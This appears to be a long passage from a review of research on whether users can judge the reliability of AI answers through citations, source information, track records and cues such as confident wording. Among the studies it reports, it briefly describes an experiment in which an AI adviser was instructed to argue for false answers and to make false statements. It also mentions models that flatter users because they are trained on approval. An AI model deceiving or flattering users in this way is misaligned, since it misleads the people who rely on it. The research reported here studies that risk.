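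Looking for conflicts of interest wouldn't help here, because a citation can be wrong without anyone having one. Accountability is more useful to consider. A scientist who cites a page that doesn't support the claim risks their reputation, so readers have some reason to trust the citation. The model risks nothing, though the company behind it might. Wu and colleagues mention that Air Canada eventually had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. But a company is unlikely to suffer for one bad link about a herb, so the user should check the linked page rather than assume it supports the claim.

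### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence, evidence of their interests, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges his approach of assessing the experts instead of the issue, though it accepts that novices are badly placed to settle the issue themselves. Each of Goldman's five kinds of evidence has a counterpart for AI systems.

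Novices usually can't check the premises of an expert's argument, but Goldman thinks they can learn something from how two experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He gives less weight to quick, smooth replies, because lawyers can coach a witness to give them. Such replies are even weaker evidence of expertise when they come from a language model, because models are fluent on almost any subject. Asking one model to argue both sides doesn't recreate a debate between experts, because the same gaps in its knowledge affect both sides.

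Agreement counts only if the sources are at least partly independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. In terms of likelihood ratios:

ratio for two agreeing sources = ratio for the first × (chance the second agrees if the first is right ÷ chance the second agrees if the first is wrong)

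Suppose you think the supplement is as likely to be safe as not, and a model that is right 80% of the time says it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 4, so your belief rises to 0.80. If a second model is equally reliable and makes its errors independently, its agreement multiplies the ratio by another 4, and your belief rises to 0.94. If the second model would agree 90% of the time whether the first was right or wrong, its agreement multiplies the ratio by 1, so your belief stays at 0.80. If it would agree 95% of the time when the first was right and 60% when the first was wrong, your belief rises to 0.86.

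Models that learned from the same web pages are likely to make some of the same errors, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent experts. How much less depends on how often their errors overlap on that kind of question, which someone would have to measure. By Goldman's reasoning, a second system's agreement adds the most evidence when that system could have caught the first one's mistake, for example because it searched different documents.

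Degrees and professional licences help people appraise a human expert. The nearest equivalents for a model are scores on standard tests and reports by outside evaluators. These can be informative, but a developer can choose which scores to advertise, and a test of the model doesn't cover the instructions a deployer adds later. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) also points out that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to recognise when a question is beyond its competence.

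To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks a novice can discover a person's interests relatively easily. Anyone can guess that the company behind a chatbot wants to make money, but it's much harder to find out whether this affected a particular answer. Goldman worries most about biases that a whole field shares, because a second opinion doesn't reveal them. If every developer trains its models on users' approval, all the models may flatter users in similar ways.

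Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Almost nobody today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Chatbot users can likewise find out whether a suggested repair fixed the car. Researchers can learn much more by testing the same model on thousands of questions with known answers. But a model's record in one subject may not carry over to others, and the developer can update the model, or the deployer can change its instructions, without changing its name. Some errors also take users years to notice, such as advice that causes slow liver damage.

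### From human sources to AI systems

The hope that people will judge AI answers sensibly by their source depends on four premises:

1. Information about the sources of an AI answer is available to users.
2. Users look for it.
3. Users interpret what they find correctly.
4. Users then adjust their beliefs by about the right amount.

If all four premises are true, users can protect themselves from many wrong or slanted answers even when they can't check the content. Evidence about human sources makes some of the premises plausible, but it can't establish them for AI systems.

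The premise about availability is false if something changes answers and users can't discover it with reasonable effort. Hidden instructions seem to meet both conditions, so the premise is false for part of the deployer's layer. It may still be true of cited documents, so the premises need separate tests for each layer.

Records of real use could refute the premise about searching by showing that people rarely open sources that are one click away. The records would have to cover questions where checking was worth the effort. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) notes that the source adds nothing when you can verify a claim by inspecting it, so someone who ignores a chatbot's citations but runs the code it wrote has still checked. Users' accounts of their habits wouldn't settle the matter, because people described their searches for health information differently from how they conducted them.

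The premise about interpretation would be false if people who had looked at the source information still couldn't tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. It would also be false if they regularly credited the wrong layer, for example by taking a health agency's name as support for a sentence that isn't on its page.

The premise about belief is the easiest to confuse with the others, because people can describe a conflict of interest accurately and still follow the advice. An experiment could refute it by randomly telling some users about a sponsor, confirming that they understood, and finding that they chose the sponsored product as often as everyone else. If they chose it only slightly less often, that wouldn't be enough to support the premise, because the estimators in the coin-jar experiment discounted their advisers' figures and still ended up worse off.

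Users need all four steps to succeed, so even moderate failure rates compound. If each step succeeded 70% of the time when the earlier steps had succeeded, the whole process would work in about 24% of cases. Overseers go through the same steps, but their employers can give them access to the hidden instructions and pay them for the time it takes to check.

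## Whether users open the documents an AI system cites

Users can check the cited documents more easily than any other part of an AI answer. Someone who reads the chatbot's paragraph about the supplement can open the manufacturer's page with one click, but can't view the deployer's instructions that way. If people rarely look even at the documents, few are likely to investigate the less visible layers.

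### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

Since 2024, Google has shown AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages, with links to the pages they cite. The best-known figures on what people do with those links come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew tracked the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app for this purpose, and who made 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. In April, Pew repeated the searches to find out which ones produced a summary, and compared the links on each results page with the next address the person had visited.

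People clicked a source cited in an AI summary in about 1% of visits to search pages that had a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. Participants who saw any summaries got them in about 24 searches each during the month, so at a rate of 1%, the average person would open a cited source once every three or four months.

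The comparison between click rates of 8% and 15% is observational, so it doesn't prove that summaries stop people clicking. Google produced a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words, but for only 8% of those with one or two. Somebody who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, while somebody who types a whole question may want only the answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, found that the gap in clicks remained after they controlled for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits, but these controls can't fully capture what the person was looking for.

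The 1% figure could be off in either direction. Pew may have missed some clicks because it matched only the first three links in each summary, although 88% of summaries cited three or more sources, and because some summaries may have changed between March and April. It may also have overcounted, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, it credited the click to the summary. None of these problems seems big enough to make the true figure large.

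A more serious limit is that readers can judge a source by its name without opening it, which was also true in the study of health websites. About 6% of the links in the summaries led to US government websites, and another 15% led to Wikipedia, YouTube or Reddit, which most people know well enough to judge. Many searches also aren't important enough for people to check the answer. The Pew data therefore show that people rarely open cited pages, but not that they ignore who is cited.

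### Newer measurements

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing different searches. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. For a randomly chosen group, a browser extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of these participants noticed no change or weren't sure.

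When Google produced an overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people for whom the extension hid it. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often. So the overviews cause people to visit fewer websites. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is about 3 clicks per hundred searches with an overview if "all clicks" covers only those searches, and more if it covers every search. Either rate is higher than Pew's 1%, perhaps partly because phones may hide the sources until the user taps "Show more".

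Agarwal and Sen also sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. This group made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google normally, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. The comparison is rough because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the extension. Google searches in general often end without a click to a website. As many as 68% of US searches did in early 2026, according to an analysis reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

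People open cited pages far more often when they wanted to read such pages anyway. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment from late 2024 with 37,561 people who searched the Washington Post's website. Some of them got AI answers that cited up to five of the newspaper's own articles, and they opened a cited article after 14.3% of their searches. But people search a newspaper's site to find articles, and they already know who published them, so many of these clicks were probably made to read the article rather than to check the source. Click counts can also miss people who judge a source by its name without opening it.

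### When people are asked to judge accuracy

In a study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 undergraduates used nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer a set of questions. Most people who use a search engine haven't set out to evaluate anything, but these students were asked to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy. The instructions didn't mention references.

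Students' hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. This was true even of Qwen, a Chinese system whose references Ouyang and Narechania had scored as the least accurate.

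Twelve students are too few to establish a rate. The questions were also harmless, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and a student who remembers the answer from school has good reason not to click. But asking people to judge accuracy should make them check more, so it is hard to explain the low rates by saying they had no reason to evaluate the answers. The Stanford assessment of high school students found much the same with websites.

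### Trust in citations nobody opens

Citations can make an answer seem more trustworthy to people who never look at them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024. Each person asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were randomly assigned zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got relevant addresses, and others got addresses picked at random from other people's questions.

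| Citations per answer | Average trust (1 to 10) | Participants who checked at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 25% |
| Five | 8.17 | 58% |

Both increases in trust are statistically significant but small, at less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference between one citation and five is not significant.

Ding and colleagues say that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their published numbers support this less strongly than the claim suggests. In their main analysis, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, which leaves random citations only 0.13 points ahead of none. They didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. They also treated roughly 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

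Participants could tell a random citation from a relevant one only by moving the mouse over it, which they did for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). In the other 90%, the two kinds of citation looked identical. It's hard to see how random citations could have lowered trust in answers where nobody saw the addresses, so much of the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is probably noise. If so, random citations reassure people about as much as relevant ones when people don't check them.

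The program chose even the relevant citations after the answer was written, by sending the finished answer to Google and citing the top results. A participant who thought the answer was based on the citations was therefore mistaken, and opening the links wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

### Whether checking lowers trust

Participants in the same experiment trusted answers less when they had checked a citation. Ding and colleagues prefer the explanation that people checked because they already had doubts. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means being willing to stop monitoring them. Participants may instead have disliked what they found, or difficult questions may have made them both more doubtful and more curious.

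The experiment can't settle this, because participants chose what to check and rated each answer only once, possibly after checking its citations. People who had found a random citation didn't trust the chatbot's next answers any less, which counts against the first explanation, that irrelevant sources put people off. But there were few such cases, and someone can distrust one answer without distrusting the chatbot. A better experiment would collect a rating before participants could see the citations, tell a randomly chosen half to open them, and then collect a second rating from everyone.

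I think the evidence leans towards doubt coming first, at least most of the time.

If that is right, people are least likely to check a wrong answer when it sounds confident, and AI systems sound more confident when they search the web. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems' answers to 11,000 real search queries. A GPT model used words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often with web search than without it. These words were rarer still in Google's AI Overviews, though a different model writes those. Some of the extra confidence may be justified, because searching can make answers more accurate, but a confident tone gives readers less reason to look at the sources.

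### What people say they check

People's accounts suggest more checking than the click records do. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), one survey respondent said they often opened the links when the task was important. Others said they searched Google for reputable sites that agreed with the AI, or looked further only if something seemed off. One complained that having to check the results defeats the purpose of using AI.

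Surveys of students, like the old focus groups on health websites, are limited by their reliance on self-reports. Wei and Shang describe one survey that asked 650 students at four universities about their verification habits but did not objectively measure whether the checks worked. In another study they review, students who understood how language models work reported more fact-checking, while students with some kinds of confidence in using AI reported less.

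These reports could be honest and still be consistent with a 1% click rate. Most searches are about things like opening times, so a person who checks only what matters might check one search in a hundred. Someone who checks by running a new search doesn't click the cited link, so Pew's 1% excludes that check.

If many people checked AI Overviews by searching further, those who saw the overviews should have searched more. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they made about 98 searches in two weeks, compared with 93 among people who didn't see them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Washington Post's readers did run more follow-up searches when they got AI answers (after 22% of searches, compared with 10% without AI answers), but they may have been looking for more information rather than checking the answer. Some people may still have checked by searching, but neither result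 is evidence that many did.

A new search may also lead to another AI answer, as 42% of the searches in Agarwal and Sen's study would have done. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people using a chatbot also had a button that opened a search engine without AI summaries. They abandoned the button and went to Google instead, perhaps more out of habit than because they liked AI summaries, but Google could still show them another AI answer. That second answer may not be independent of the first, and Wei and Shang point out that asking the same model to reconsider its answer may just reproduce the error.

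### Whether the cited page supports the answer

A user who opens a link still has to check whether the page supports the AI's statement. Huang and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements. Those systems are long out of date, so the figure is not a current failure rate, but it shows that an answer can have many citations and still be poorly supported by them.

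Users also can't assume that an AI system that cites sources more often is more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across all six models, the correlation between citing sources and accuracy was weak and not significant, though with so few models the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

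AI systems also cite only some of the pages they find. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited about 13% of the pages that its searches returned, and Grok cited about 2%. Leaving out most results is sensible, since many will be irrelevant or repetitive, but a reader who opens every citation still won't see the pages the system left out. Huang and colleagues found that AI summaries also used some cited pages more than others, drawing more on Wikipedia and longer pages than on social media posts.

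*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Huang et al., 2026) reports an audit of 55,393 popular searches in which nearly 30% of the websites cited in the overviews did not appear among the ordinary results for the same search. A user who scrolls down to see whether an overview's sources rank well may therefore not find them.

### Cited pages written by AI

Some of the pages AI systems cite were also written by AI. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about health, politics and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them. An AI-text detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated.

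| System | Share of cited pages classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares are probably higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detector on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, and it missed about 31%, assuming AI wrote them all. The detector very rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing, so those errors should matter less. The shares for individual systems also include unreadable pages in the total, which lowers them further.

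An AI-generated page is harder to judge by its source because there may be no author whose expertise a reader could look up, though the page can still be accurate and a person may have checked it carefully. Familiar website names offer some protection, since 97% of the AI-generated pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, but they don't help with the many sites a reader has never heard of.

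Conflicts of interest make this worse. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that publish AI-generated lists of the best products in a category and rank their own first. Suppose the supplement's manufacturer publishes such a list, and the chatbot cites it when recommending the supplement. A user who opens the link will find that the citation is accurate, but will learn only that the manufacturer recommends its own product. To learn more, they would have to read laterally.

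About 12% of the answers to health questions in this audit had no citations for readers to open.

### Interfaces that make checking easier

Designers can change how much people look at sources, but getting people to read one is harder. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of showing a chatbot's sources to people who were writing with its help, including cards that appear under the mouse, a collapsible list, a sidebar and a footer. The design affected how people explored the citations and how often they used them in their writing. In every version, people opened the full text less than once per round on average.

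In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants were more than twice as likely to check at least one citation when an answer had five instead of one. This may not mean they were more careful, since five citation numbers give people more chances to move the mouse over one by accident or out of curiosity. Participants trusted the answers about equally in both cases.

Agarwal and Sen found that AI Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where they usually are. When Google had placed them lower, people visited outside websites about as often whether or not the extension hid the overviews. Moving the overviews down might therefore send more people to the sources, but Google chooses the position partly by the kind of search, so testing this would require an experiment that varied the position at random.

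In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people said that checking sources took considerable effort, and they preferred designs that quoted the part of the source behind a claim. This seems promising because it removes most of the work of checking whether a page supports a claim. If the answer says that studies found a supplement had no effect on the liver and the quoted passage is about sleep, the user can see the problem without leaving the chat. But the system would have to copy the passage faithfully, and even a faithful quotation doesn't show that the source's author sells the supplement.

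Such a design could double the number of clicks and still leave people believing the same false answers. To test whether it works, researchers would have to give people answers already known to be right or wrong, record what people check, and see whether they then accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Wei and Shang examined 14 studies of students and AI in detail, and none measured both whether checks succeeded and whether students then relied on the AI appropriately.

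## Whether users can tell how reliable an AI system is

People who don't open an AI system's links can still learn from experience how far to trust it. A user who got good advice from a chatbot about a dripping tap but bad advice about a tax form has some idea of when to believe it. This helps only if users find out which earlier answers were right. Users can also go by how an answer sounds, but that helps only if right answers sound different from wrong ones.

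### Measuring how far people follow advice

Psychologists often measure reliance with a judge-adviser experiment. As *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it, a person (the judge) makes a first judgement, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

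Suppose you guess that a jar holds 200 sweets, an adviser says 300, and you settle on 230. You moved 30% of the way towards the adviser's number, so the advice has a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if you ignore the advice and 1 if you adopt it completely.

The best weight to give advice depends on the adviser. If your errors and the adviser's are independent and about the same size, the best weight is 0.5, which means averaging the two estimates. It is 0 if the adviser picks numbers at random. To test calibration, researchers therefore have to vary the adviser's accuracy and see whether people's reliance rises and falls with it. When a question has only two possible answers, researchers count how often people end up with the adviser's answer, or measure how far people's confidence moves towards it.

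People seem fairly good at learning which human advisers to follow. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which judges relied more on advisers who had been accurate, or whose confidence had matched their accuracy. Sometimes judges did this without ever learning the right answers. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), people guessed the dates of historical events after advisers gave them a date and a range. Even someone who didn't know the date of the US constitution could tell that 1450 was wrong, and a range of 1100 to 2020 would show that the adviser was unsure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people also came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which helps them identify accurate advisers as long as their own answers are mostly right.

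### Learning from an AI adviser's record

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can also learn the quality of an AI adviser that argues its case in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. On average they got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

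The researchers told the AI model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer either every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each answer | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
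|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

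In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 American undergraduates, participants who learned the right answer after each conversation relied less on an adviser that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no difference. On the fifth question, which participants were especially unsure about, 61% of those given feedback still followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. About 40% would have switched answers by chance.

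In the third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer on this question. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of participants when its earlier answers had been right and 21% when they had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

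The 67% were wrong to change their minds, but they had some reason to. They had seen the adviser answer four out of four questions correctly, and across the experiments, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The people without feedback were worse off because they had no comparable evidence about the adviser's record.

The one-line hints stated an answer without giving reasons. People followed them less often than they followed the AI in conversation (17% against 42% overall), but a good record increased reliance on both by a similar factor. This suggests that people were learning whether the adviser's recommendations were a good sign of the right answer, rather than developing personal trust in it. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive regardless of how reliable it was.

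Even without feedback, people sometimes noticed that an argument was false. In the second experiment's first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the adviser changed the minds of 88% of those it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted its false claims were just as ready to follow it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

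Across the pooled experiments, an AI adviser arguing for the truth had an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% sure of their answer, and about 1 point with people who were 50% sure. Most people who ask a chatbot a question are probably closer to 50% sure.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was an AI or a human, though 94% of those who had talked to the AI guessed correctly. The human advisers knew no more than the people they advised, and about half the time they had to argue for an answer they had rejected themselves. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared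 with about 5% for the AI. The result shows that people follow a well-informed AI more than a stranger, which is less surprising than a general preference for machines over people would be.

In the first conversation of that experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with, which left little room for a good record to raise the rate. People seem to start with high trust in AI advisers, and feedback mainly reduces that trust when the adviser turns out to be wrong.

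Feedback didn't help people work out why an adviser was wrong. After the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that an adviser's false statements were errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The adviser that had always been wrong was in fact following instructions, but participants rated the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The difference matters because an ignorant adviser is most likely to be wrong where the subject is hard, while an instructed one is wrong wherever it has been told to be.

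No real chatbot is wrong every time, and participants had only five short conversations and no money at stake. They might learn more over months of use, or try harder if mistakes had consequences. But the feedback in these experiments was immediate and certain, which is rare outside a laboratory.

### Advice from an unexplained system

Users may not need feedback if they are told how accurate the system is. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested this with 377 Americans in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (a DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information someone receives). Participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. After each estimate, an "AI Assistant" said either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of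 a $6 bonus.

The researchers told about half the participants nothing about how the AI worked. They told the rest how its developers had trained it and that it was right about 76% of the time, correctly identifying about 83% of people over 21 and 70% of people under 21. This information barely changed how people used the AI's recommendations, and their final answers were no more accurate. When asked afterwards how often the AI was right, the informed group said 68% on average and the uninformed group said 67%. One reason for the small effect may be that the uninformed group's estimate was already fairly close to the true figure. A system that people greatly overrate would better test whether this information helps.

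Both groups would mostly have done better by following the AI. If any probability above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the recommendation and 66.2% after it, while the AI was right 76.3% of the time. After hearing its advice, 91% of participants were still less accurate than the AI.

Participants adjusted their beliefs by the wrong amount when the AI said that someone was over 21. The AI gave that answer for 83% of people who were over 21 and 30% of people who weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.83 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.8. Someone who thinks there is a 45% chance that a person is over 21 should therefore move to about 69%, a rise of 24 points. Participants who started between 40% and 50% raised their estimates by only about 8 points. Those who had been nearly certain that the person was under 21 moved too far. Their average estimate rose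 from 2.5% to 32%, when by the same formula it should have reached only about 7%.

That large jump may have been sensible. People whose first answers were so often wrong should not have been 97.5% sure about a stranger's age, and the AI's disagreement may have reminded them of this. The small changes by people who were unsure are harder to justify, since those people had the most to gain from the advice.

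These participants relied too little on a fairly good AI, while those in the conversations often followed a bad one. The recommendation, "More likely Over 21," came without reasons, much like the one-line hints that Jones and colleagues found much less persuasive than conversation. How much people rely on an AI system therefore seems to depend partly on how it presents its advice, which may be unrelated to how often it is right.

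### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes two apparently opposite findings from older research on whether people trust machines. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported algorithm aversion, in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it was more accurate than human judgement. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, in which people preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Castelo and colleagues found the same year that aversion was stronger for subjective tasks that seem to need human insight.

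These findings are compatible if reliance depends on what people have seen the algorithm do, what the task is and who else could do it. Someone who hasn't seen an algorithm fail may expect it to be nearly perfect, and then judge it harshly when it isn't. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) mentions this low tolerance for mistakes as one explanation of aversion. In the conversation experiments, people likewise relied heavily on the AI advisers at first, then much less after seeing them make errors. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that experts in a field are often more averse than other people. Experts need the advice less and may be better at spotting its mistakes.

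In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed with either ChatGPT or another participant how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. The researchers told them truthfully which adviser they had, although only 64% of those talking to a person believed it. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human adviser (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations) and more rational. Average donations didn't differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the AI and £28.30 after talking to a person.

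The experiment can't rule out that trust in AI affects what people do. When the two kinds of adviser suggested an amount, it was almost the same, about £36, so people who followed either would have given similar sums. The experiment also can't show whether the extra trust was deserved, because a donation has no correct size.

AI advice does less well against professional advice. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to rate advice on debts, investments and other financial matters. The researchers wrote three versions of each piece of advice, in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, and kept the facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation the same. Some participants saw correct labels, some saw none and some saw false ones, so only the first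 group knew which source each text represented.

People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations. The planner's style also scored higher on eight measures when the texts had no labels, so much of the preference came from the writing. Correct labels added little, but false labels could raise ratings of the AI's text. In a further comparison, people rated the AI's text 0.47 standard deviations higher for overall quality when it was labeled as the planner's than when it had no label.

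The content was the same, so the planner's style made people more willing to follow advice that was no better. But the participants were judging short texts about somebody else's money, and the style might impress them less when they are deciding about their own. Labels do not always matter either. In *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026), 30 students found information labelled as AI-generated as helpful as information labelled as human-written, but a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

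### Cues that stand in for expertise

Users who don't know how accurate an AI system has been have to rely on cues such as fluency, length, confidence, an expert manner or the presence of citations. A cue is useful only if it correlates with accuracy. To test whether people follow a cue regardless of accuracy, researchers have to vary the cue while keeping the answer's substance the same.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how the wording of a model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. In the experiments, 301 Americans read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers varied the confidence expressed (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the explanation's length (long, short or missing). The models are now old, but the study is about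 how people react to the wording.

People believed answers more when the model sounded more confident and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. With the models' ordinary explanations, they did so about 59 or 60% of the time, while the models' internal probabilities favored the right answer at least 74% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about accuracy that the ordinary explanations didn't convey.

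When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its reliability more accurately. A confident tone can be a good cue if developers make it match accuracy, but otherwise it may mislead users. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which English-language models were less accurate when they used words expressing certainty.

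Length may matter less in other settings. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neither the length nor the readability of an AI assistant's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. But the answers differed by only about 21 words between conditions, and they also differed in how personal they were, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. It also can't isolate the effect of readability, which is close to what people mean by fluency.

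Confident wording can also discourage people from looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short story. The researchers had removed a step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. They also varied the wording, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt". People reported an error in 50% of cautious explanations and 41% of confident ones, yet they trusted both about equally.

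Those percentages appear to include flawless explanations, because they are too low to be averages for the flawed ones alone. Some of the difference could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But Park and colleagues found that confident wording had its largest effect on explanations with a missing step, which were already the hardest to catch. People noticed only 39% of those, compared with 69% of contradictions. An invented detail appears in the text, but a reader has to know what belongs in an argument to notice a missing step.

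An AI system can also seem expert by showing its work. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot display "thinking" in an expert style described it as competent, logical and trustworthy, and expected its advice to be dependable. Some found it cold and were less willing to follow its advice, so an expert manner doesn't always increase reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can raise trust even when they don't support the answer well.

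People have some ability to tell good answers from bad. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), they rated genuine answers as clearly more accurate than made-up ones. But they didn't think more highly of a system's answers when it often refused to answer, although a system that declines when it doesn't know should be more reliable when it does reply. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions depended more on whether the AI was certain than on whether it was right. Their confidence was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was certain than when it wasn't, and about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong.

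The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about a subject helps users judge an AI system's reliability. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people with less investment expertise felt more influenced by an AI adviser, though the evidence that they moved further towards its advice was weaker. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were not.

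### When unchecked trust is reasonable

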